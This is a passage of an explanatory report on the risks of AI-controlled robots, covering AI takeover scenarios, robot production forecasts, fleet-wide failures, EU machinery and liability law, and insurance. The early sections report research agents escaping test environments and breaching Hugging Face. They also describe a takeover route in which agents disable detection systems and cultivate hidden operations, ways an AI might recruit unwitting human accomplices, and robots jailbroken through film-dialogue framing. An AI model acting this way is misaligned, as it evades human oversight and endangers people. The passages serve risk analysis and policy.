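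People did regain control. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs, and it later locked away the research model. That worked because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, whereas Karnofsky's scenario depends on AIs having servers that nobody can switch off. The delay is more worrying, because agents had first got online in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face took three days to find the intruders in its network and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The damage was to computers, and the incident provides little evidence about whether an AI could get people to do physical work for it.

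Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the route she describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to catch them, and bring each new, more capable model into the group. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI. By the time governments and armies depend on these AI systems, the agents can seize physical power. Writing in August 2026, she expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden operation within six months.

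"More than half" is only an impression, because nobody has defined the scale, and the later steps may well be harder than the earlier ones. A commenter on the post listed seven possible mechanisms for a takeover, including a sudden robot coup, and thought that most would not be available within six months. On Cotra's route, the AI would not need them that soon, as long as people kept supplying it with chips and electricity in the belief that it was working for them.

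### People as a bottleneck

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that an AI's need for human help is a safeguard that robots would remove. It cites a current lawsuit, which alleges that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. He waited, but the truck did not come and he went home. The institute says the plan would not have had that chance to fail if the model had controlled a robot. It also acknowledges that the behaviour arose in a long conversation with one person, and that it knows of no evidence of current models pursuing such goals unprompted.

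Accomplices might also report the AI. Suppose it has to approach 50 people to find the ten it needs, and each person has a 2% chance of reporting the approach. The chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 50 and the 2% are guesses, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people approached. An AI could reduce it by splitting the work into errands that look innocent, as the Future of Life Institute suggests. For example, a courier who thinks he is delivering laboratory supplies would see no reason to report the job.

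Using robots would also have drawbacks for an AI beyond human control. Robots keep logs, strangers notice them, and a maker can often withdraw a whole fleet at once, as Waymo did when it took its cars off the freeways. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects makers' ability to withdraw robots to weaken, because robots need fast responses and cannot rely on a connection, which gives makers good reason to run the model on the robot itself. A developer can block a misused chatbot on its own servers, but it may not be able to reach a copy on a robot that someone has taken offline.

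The institute accepts that, for now, an AI would "certainly" find it easier to persuade people than to use a robot, but expects that to change within years rather than decades. The main question is whether robots with capable hands will arrive before software that can do robotics research by itself, and the institute thinks they could. If the software comes first, people may already have kept or lost control by the time robots are good enough to matter, and the robots would then affect only what happens afterwards.

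### Keeping the electricity on

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. An AI that killed or drove away the people who provide these would soon stop running. Until machines can do that work, an AI with the goal of staying in operation has a strong reason to keep people alive and at their jobs, which gives people some bargaining power.

An AI that controls people needs robots less than it may seem, because it can keep those people working. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought, divides a future industrial boom into three phases: human labour directed by AI, then robots that can reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. Many people already take instructions from software, and they might not notice much difference if the software's aims changed.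 A shortage of robots is therefore a much greater limit on an AI that wants to do without people than on one that wants to rule them.

For the more extreme case, the number of robots matters. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching a billion a year, enough to match the world's manual workers within a few years, would require a 62,500-fold increase in output, or about 16 doublings.

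A billion robots a year is far more than an AI would need just to keep its computers running. Power stations and chip factories already rely heavily on fixed machines, and the work left for people includes a lot of maintenance. The last column of the table shows when total humanoid production since the start of 2025 would pass 10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. The total doesn't subtract robots that wear out.

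| Output doubles every | Time for 16 doublings | Output reaches a billion a year | 10 million built in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 years | 2033 | 2030 |
| 1 year | 16 years | 2041 | 2034 |
| 2 years | 32 years | 2057 | 2041 |

The doubling time from 2022 to 2025 was six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against relying on it. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because most of the machines can't yet do much useful work. If that doesn't change, demand will run out long before 2033.

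### What limits production

Denain and Rivière checked which parts would run out first. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output of two of the main types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. If humanoid production doubled every year, it would reach that ceiling in 2030.

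Factories also take time to build. A new one takes six to nine months in China if the budget is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant.

The researchers then suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Even the lowest of these figures implies a doubling time of about nine months since 2025, so the one-year row in the table is slow if demand is that high, though it may still be too fast if robots remain exhibition pieces.

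Wartime production supports these estimates. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25 before. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, starting from almost nothing, but the industry took four years to build. People who expect a fast takeover reject two of Denain and Rivière's assumptions, that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots building other robots can mostly be left out.

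### Robots that build robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its output roughly every year. He uses standard data on American industry, including input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Assuming labour is free, he uses the tables to estimate how long all the machines in the economy would take to build a second set.

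Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. Sixteen doublings would then take less than four months, compared with 16 years at Binder's rate of one a year. In a later interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder defends annual doubling even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. The two figures are too far apart for either to be much use for planning, but Binder's is the better guide to the early years because it starts from industries that exist.

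Both figures describe growth after full automation, so they don't predict when that will begin. Robot production could also grow faster than Binder's rate, because an economy can increase its output of one product much faster than it grows overall by converting factories that make something else. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, according to Denain and Rivière, and a government or an AI that prioritised humanoids could convert many car plants at once to make them.

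The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, AI systems surpass human researchers in September 2027, and by 2029 only a few niche human industries still trade with a robot economy, according to the outline in BMann Consulting's *Article: AI 2027*. Sceptics say that limited computing power could slow AI research, and that building times and regulation could slow automation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. *AI 2027* disputes the point about computing power, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers. In the scenario, very intelligent AI comes first, and robots follow quickly because that AI directs their production.

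The authors have since changed their dates, so the order of events is more useful than the years. Even so, a robot economy in 2029 is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's analysis, in which producers would spend much of 2028 building factories after a surge in demand at the end of 2027. It could happen only if a superhuman planner managed factory construction far better than people do. A planner might manage that, but concrete would still take time to set, and somebody would still have to install and test precision machinery.

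*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario, has household robots reaching the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 cars only between 2028 and 2030. Those cars were good but confined to a few cities. All of these are stories or models by people who already expect AI to transform the economy, not surveys of roboticists.

### What robot hands can do

Many roboticists doubt that the machines will be useful that soon. Besides warning about falls, Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous through their makers' current methods, which rely largely on video of people using their hands. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which video doesn't record. Striking a match with numb fingers, for example, is hard even when you can see what you're doing. Speech and image recognition drew on decades of work on how to record sound and pictures, and Brooks thinks there is nothing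 comparable for touch.

The most spectacular recent demonstrations don't refute his point. China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) cites, as part of its evidence, Unitree humanoids that vaulted, kicked and sparred at China's Spring Festival Gala. The robots showed remarkable balance, but the fights were choreographed, and a robot can do a flying kick without having the dexterity to fasten a button.

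Other results are harder for Brooks to dismiss. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites robot hands that have used scissors and prepared loose-leaf tea. Denain and Rivière observe that better software has often made up for crude hardware, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. They add that warehouses and light factories, which will probably buy robots first, don't need anything like a human hand. Brooks's objection is also to training robots on video, and companies can add touch sensors if video isn't enough.

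Reliability seems a bigger obstacle to robots soon running industry alone. If a repair at a power station has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole repair without help in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% a step, it will succeed about 82% of the time, which is still poor if no person is left to deal with the failures. A robot that can retry would do better, but some mistakes in a power station cannot be undone.

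Better hands would also make robots harder to mass-produce. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. The first few million humanoids may therefore have clumsier hands.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that no AI could do without people today, and probably none could by 2030. The case for expecting this still to be true in 2040 is much weaker, because it assumes that neither investment in robotics nor AI help with the research will solve a problem on which there is already visible progress.

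### Robot soldiers and police

Dexterity matters much less for seizing power by force. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Robots that obeyed whoever held the controls would remove that check. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that anyone who controlled many capable robots could be extremely difficult to dislodge.

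This danger does not require an AI with aims of its own, because a general or a president could use such a force while every machine in it stayed within the bounds its user set. The same force would also be useful to an AI that had taken control of the machines' software. Karnofsky thinks armies might by then have already put AIs in control of many drones and other weapons.

An AI could use drones instead of humanoid robots. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones in 2025, though few were weapons, and the war in Ukraine showed that workshops can make millions of small attack drones without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges. A drone can kill a protester without hands or the ability to balance on two legs, so the bottlenecks in humanoid production do little to reduce the threat.

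A ruler with drones would still need some people. Drones can kill or frighten a crowd, but they are bad at making arrests or guarding a ministry for a month. People also have to charge, arm and repair them. These workers could refuse, as soldiers have, but there would be fewer of them, and they could be far from the people their machines were killing. That makes refusal less likely, though nobody knows by how much.

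GPT-6 Astra's obedience in the robot-arm trials gives little reason to rely on robots to refuse unlawful orders, though in principle one might. Whoever buys the robots also chooses what they are trained to refuse, so a ruler planning a coup would not ask for robots trained to refuse to take part.

Industrial growth could also affect the balance of power between countries. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in expanding robot production, and whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If so, a government that didn't build the most capable AI could still end up with the most machines.

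The risk of a takeover within one country depends heavily on who can change the robots' software. The Physical AI Safety Institute notes that one compromised model or update channel can affect many robots at once. Shared software left every Waymo car with the flooding defect in the same way. In an army of robots, one person or one AI with access to the update channel could take control of all of them. A government could reduce the risk by buying from several makers that share no software and by requiring separate officials to approve each update, but this would cost more and slow repairs.

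## Whether out-of-bounds robots should be a risk category of their own

A single update could put an army of robots under new control or make a fleet of cleaning robots fail at once. Some researchers think dangers like this set AI-driven robots apart from both ordinary machinery and chatbots, while others think existing law covers them well enough. Whether these robots get their own risk category affects who tests a robot before sale, which insurer pays when it hurts someone, and which regulator can take it off the market.

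### Four groups of risks

Perlo and colleagues make the fullest case for treating embodied AI separately. They sort its risks into four groups. Physical risks are deliberate and accidental injury. Informational risks include home robots that record the people around them or repeat propaganda. Economic risks include lost jobs and a concentration of wealth among robot owners. Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability, and the distress of people who fall in love with a robot that its maker then alters.

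Much of this has little to do with robots leaving their intended bounds. A robot that takes over a warehouse worker's job is doing what its owner bought it for, and the researchers write that economic harm may come from robots that work too well. When they compared the four groups with policy in the US, the EU and the UK, they found the widest gaps in the economic and social groups and the most robust rules in the physical and informational groups. Their survey is therefore a better argument for a policy on automation than for new rules on rogue robots.

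The researchers find narrower gaps for physical harm. Nobody has a process for certifying a robot that may enter homes, shops and schools, few reliable tests of such robots exist, and the rules on monitoring them after sale are vague. The researchers want governments to require certification before deployment. Each robot would have a "model card" describing how its maker trained it and where it is meant to operate, and a black box that stores its sensor data from the minutes before an accident. A toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine. Although they are the main advocates of a separate risk category, the researchers want governments to add these requirements to existing frameworks rather than write a new legal code.

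### The case for separation

Barez draws too sharp a contrast when he argues that robot safety depends on context, as in his kettle example, while chatbot safety is absolute because a model should refuse to write a bomb recipe whoever asks. A chatbot's answer about drug doses can be right for a nurse and dangerous for someone in a crisis. But a chatbot receives most of its context as text, while a robot has to infer it from its sensors, and some of what matters is not visible. For example, a robot may not be able to see whether a person's heart has stopped or they are only asleep, and chest compressions, which can break ribs, would be an assault on a sleeping person.

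Barez also describes experiments in which he and American colleagues used text alone to make AI-controlled robots act dangerously. The robots refused direct commands to hit someone, but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

A sceptic can reply that the same trick works on chatbots, so a safer language model would solve both problems. Perlo and colleagues answer that it would help but would not prevent a malfunction during surgery or the hacking of a vehicle. In the robot-arm trials, GPT-6 Astra attempted acts that it declined when Grover only asked about them, which supports their position on different grounds. Barez is one of Perlo's co-authors, so agreement between the two should not count as two independent opinions.

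Another argument for a separate category is that these robots fall outside the usual focus of two groups of experts. People who study catastrophic AI risk tend to pass over accidents that injure one person, and engineers who deal with everyday accidents are used to machines that repeat a program. A household robot run by a foundation model causes local harm, but the harm is hard to reverse and could become more frequent as fleets grow. Software developers can often test an agent on an exact copy of the system it will work in and restore a backup if it deletes something, while a robot maker's simulations never quite match a real kitchen and no backup can undo an injury. This is a good reason to fund research but a weaker one for separate regulation, because existing laws can be adequate even when a subject has too few researchers.

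### The case against

Machinery law, product liability and vehicle regulation exist to deal with physical harm. Someone whose hand is crushed by a robot arm needs compensation whether the arm was following a program or an AI model. Advocates of a new category reply that these laws are designed for machines whose behaviour can be specified and tested in advance. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which now test materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate embodied AI.

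The best way to regulate robots without anticipating their every movement is to regulate results. A law can require weak motors, a limit on contact force and an independent stop. These requirements work well against hard blows, but they would not prevent a robot from gently putting unlabelled tablets in a child's snack bowl.

One objection is that a robot that often drops plates won't sell, so clumsy machines will disappear before they hurt many people. Perlo and colleagues accept that safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple, but they expect the rush to sell products to outweigh it. Owners' satisfaction is also very weak evidence that a robot is free of rare dangers. They will return a robot that breaks plates every week, but if a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody on a given day, the average wait for an injury is about 27 years.

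A harder objection to answer is that the category groups together causes with different remedies, from security patches to new gearboxes. An agency for rogue robots would need expertise in all of these causes, and might spend too much of its budget on whichever danger most resembled those in films.

Still, the same aviation authorities investigate both metal fatigue and pilot error, partly because nobody knows the cause of a crash when an investigation begins. The cause is also unknown when a humanoid robot has just kicked a customer. A shared system for reporting and investigating robot accidents therefore makes sense even if the remedies differ. This would be a category for collecting evidence, which is much more modest than a category for licensing machines.

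### Ten thousand robots with one flaw

The best technical argument for a separate category is common-cause failure. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure on a given day, the expected number of harmful failures is one a day, whether or not they share a cause.

The variance, a measure of how far the daily count strays from its average, depends on how the robots' failures are related. If *N* robots fail independently, each with daily probability *p*, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*), or about 1. Nobody is harmed on 37% of days, and six or more robots fail on the same day about once in five years. If one shared flaw makes all the robots fail together, the count is either zero or 10,000, and the variance is *N*²*p*(1 − *p*), or about 10,000. On average, all the robots fail on one day in 10,000, and none fail on the other days.

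| Fleet of 10,000 robots | Average failures a day | Variance | Failures on the worst kind of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | about 1 | six or more, about once in 5 years |
| One shared flaw | 1 | about 10,000 | 10,000, about once in 27 years |
| 1% of each robot's risk shared, 99% independent | 1 | about 101 | about 10,000, once in 2,700 years |
| Four groups, each with its own software | 1 | about 2,500 | 2,500, about once in 7 years |
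| One shared flaw, plus an independent stop that works 99% of the time | 0.01 | about 1 | about 100, once in 27 years |

A fleet with a shared flaw can also look far safer than it is. It has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. A regulator who treated those 3.65 million robot-days as independent trials would conclude from the rule of three that the daily risk was below 1 in 1.2 million, but the true risk would be more than 100 times that.

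But 10,000 failures on one day require a shared trigger as well as a shared flaw. The Waymo cars with the flooding defect did not all reach a flooded road at the same time. When robots meet the trigger one at a time, the maker can halt the other 9,999 after the first accident. The dangerous triggers are those that affect the whole fleet at once. Madhok, an analyst at the insurance broker Willis, lists a software update, a cloud outage and a vulnerability in a widely used platform as examples. She calls such scenarios speculative, and none of the accidents described earlier involved robots across a fleet injuring people at the same time.

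Common-cause failure isn't unique to robots either. A contaminated batch of medicine or a badly designed airbag harms many people through one mistake, and recall law developed to deal with such cases. The argument supports special rules for large connected fleets of powerful machines, whether or not an AI model controls them, but not for a single robot arm in a workshop.

### Staged updates and diverse software

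A maker with 10,000 robots can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to 100 of them first. If a flaw appears immediately, it affects only those 100. Rare flaws are much harder to catch this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects each robot independently on one day in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 robot-days, which would take the first 100 robots 300 days. No maker could delay an urgent security patch that long. Updating in stages also doesn't protect against an old flaw that is already in every robot and that a cloud outage alone can trigger.

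Running different software on different robots makes the worst accident smaller. With four separately developed systems, each on 2,500 robots, no single flaw affects more than a quarter of the fleet. Accidents happen four times as often, though, so the average number of injuries doesn't change. A city's hospitals could cope much better with four accidents of 2,500 casualties, years apart, than with one of 10,000. But four systems cost more to develop and maintain, and they may be less different than they appear if their makers bought the same base model or trained on much the same data.

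Based on the table, an independent stop on each robot seems to be the better investment, because it reduces both average harm and harm on the worst day. This holds only if the stops don't share a flaw, and a shared flaw is easier to avoid on a bolted-down arm than on a humanoid.

### What European machinery law covers

The claim that the law has large gaps is easiest to check in Europe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP.

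Several of its requirements apply to the accidents and scenarios already described. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping, which covers a cloud outage and the lost radio link reported in Beijing. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. A machine must also be stable enough not to fall over, which will be difficult for humanoids. Makers may exhibit machines that don't yet comply, as long as a sign says so, but somebody must protect the public during demonstrations.

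Perlo and colleagues quote two clauses that come close to the tests for going rogue. One forbids a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space", which is nearly the bounds test. The other requires that people can correct the machine at all times, so a robot that persisted despite correction would violate it. They fairly object that the second clause leaves unclear whether correction means intervening in real time or sending an update, and who should be watching. They also call the record-keeping rules contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires a year and the AI Act at least six months, but a maker that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

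A bigger uncertainty is which robots these clauses cover, since they concern machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm machinery trade association CEMA, explains that makers of such machines must assess how the machines will behave after sale, especially where they move and what tasks they do. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen is clearly self-evolving, but one whose model stopped learning before it left the factory may not be. Intertek (2025) argues that both count, because the unpredictability comes from the training, whenever it took place. Intertek sells testing and would gain from this reading, but the reasoning is sound. If regulators adopt the narrower reading, many robots run by foundation models could fall outside the clauses written for them.

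Outside testing is limited too. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six higher-risk categories that a third party must assess. One is safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. If a conventional scanner handles a robot's protective stop and a foundation model only chooses its tasks, the model might need no outside assessment, even though it determines where the robot puts the tablets. Barez's point about context does identify a gap here.

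The regulation also excludes road vehicles, aircraft, weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and some household appliances. Other laws cover most of the excluded civilian products. A robot vacuum is plainly a household appliance, but it's less clear whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes is one.

### A category the law could already create

The European Commission can add a type of machine to the list for compulsory outside assessment. It has to weigh how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how often people would be exposed. A type that presents a serious inherent risk belongs on the list if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Humanoids seem to meet both conditions, given the unfinished ISO standard and the lack of an agreed balance test.

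Showing that the risk is serious is difficult because the Commission has to consider accident data from at least the past four years, and there is hardly any for humanoids. Member states report such data only every five years, with the first reports due in July 2025, but a government concerned about a type of machine can make the Commission assess it immediately.

This seems a better route than making "rogue robot" a legal concept. It would single out humanoids because they are heavy, work near people and can fall, all of which an inspector can measure. However, it would not deal with fleets. The regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it appears to leave out the manufacturer's own updates, which reach every robot at once.

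### The AI Act's new dates

Until July 2026, AI that performed a safety function in a machine was due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap was confusing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since removed much of it. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

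*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational-safety body KAN, describes this change as late and contentious. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Parliament had wanted to exempt other regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, arguing that they already face heavy regulation. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer, a figure that supports the lobby's own case. On the other side, the consumer organisation BEUC warned of "dangerous loopholes", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

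Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves AI safety functions in limbo for two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not apply the emergency brake, and there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

For about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, machines will have to meet the new machinery rules but no detailed requirements on matters such as training data. This gap would exist even without the transfer, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI built into products generally to 2 August 2028. The transfer adds the risk that the Commission's rules arrive late or turn out weaker. EUROGIP likewise describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes.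 During the gap, the general safety requirements still apply, including to a forklift that fails to brake for a person.

### Who pays for an injury

Barez is right that courts have not tested liability law on robots run by foundation models, but the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects introduced by updates they control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one, so an injured person can bring a claim without first finding out which line of code or part of the training caused the robot's movement. The parties may still disagree about how much safety the public was entitled to expect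 from a household humanoid.

Barez expects unclear liability to push companies to sell robots quickly and leave careful engineering for later. Perlo and colleagues, including Barez, warn that uncertainty about how courts will rule could deter manufacturers from selling useful robots at all. Both effects are possible, since an established car maker with large assets has good reason to wait and a start-up with little to lose may not.

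Vehicle law shows that legislators can decide in advance who is responsible for a machine that operates itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable in the driver's place when a car drives itself. In Germany, the registered keeper of a highly automated car is strictly liable for injuries. EU drone rules require a remote pilot who takes responsibility for each flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. A care robot has no driver or pilot whose duties a company could take over, so legislators would need a new rule for who is responsible for it.

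### The United States and China

American rules are more scattered. NHTSA can investigate robotaxis and oversee recalls, as it has with Waymo. According to Madhok, Texas and Arizona have clarified that companies can be held accountable when their automated vehicles break traffic law. Federal workplace law has no standard specific to robots, so inspectors rely on general machine-guarding rules and employers' duty to remove recognised hazards. A home humanoid generally needs no federal safety approval before sale, but the consumer-product regulator can seek a recall afterwards.

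Perlo and colleagues suggest that AV STEP could be a model. Under this federal proposal, approved makers of automated vehicles would disclose how they trained and tested the vehicles and how people oversee them. But Perlo and colleagues point out that no one has decided which regulator would run such a scheme for other robots. Their complaint about missing certification is therefore more justified in the United States than in Europe.

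China has gone furthest towards treating humanoids as a separate class, with the identity codes described earlier and a humanoid standards committee under its industry ministry. Standards set out how to build and test a robot, but companies have to follow them only when a law, regulator or buyer requires it. China has also announced rules on remote software updates for automated vehicles, because an update can hide a defect or introduce a bug. Extending those rules to humanoids would address common-cause failure more directly than any standard for a single robot.

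### What insurers offer

Insurers mostly treat robot injuries as familiar events. Madhok expects traditional policies to cover most of them: workers' compensation for an injured employee, product liability for a bad design, and general liability for an injured visitor. Deciding which policy pays is harder. If a humanoid drops a heavy box on a contractor, the blame could fall on the manufacturer, the software developer, the company using the robot or the firm that maintained its sensors. Some cyber policies now explicitly include or exclude incidents caused by AI.

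A few insurance products are specific to robots. In 2025 China Pacific Insurance launched Ji Zhi Bao, a policy that covers humanoids from production to deployment, including damage to the robot, injuries to third parties and short-term testing. The insurer was willing to take on these risks, but there are so few claims to base a price on that the price may be wrong.

Insurers can also improve safety by attaching conditions to their cover. Madhok says they increasingly ask applicants how they use and control AI, much as cyber insurers ask about computer security. She works for a broker that gains when companies buy more cover, but insurers that pay for injuries do have the incentive she describes to prevent them. That incentive is weaker when a private owner has no policy that covers the robot.

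Variance matters more to an insurer than to almost anyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful failure in the fleet of 10,000 costs $100,000. The expected cost is $36.5 million a year whether the failures are independent or shared. If they are independent, the total would usually stay within about $4 million of that, so an insurer could set a premium with some confidence. If they come from a shared flaw, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and then face $1 billion in claims from a single day.

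Madhok reports that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, are studying losses of this kind. They can protect themselves by capping what they pay for any one event. If an event caused $1 billion in losses, a cap of $100 million would keep the insurer solvent, but the people injured would have to recover the other $900 million from a robot maker that might no longer be in business.
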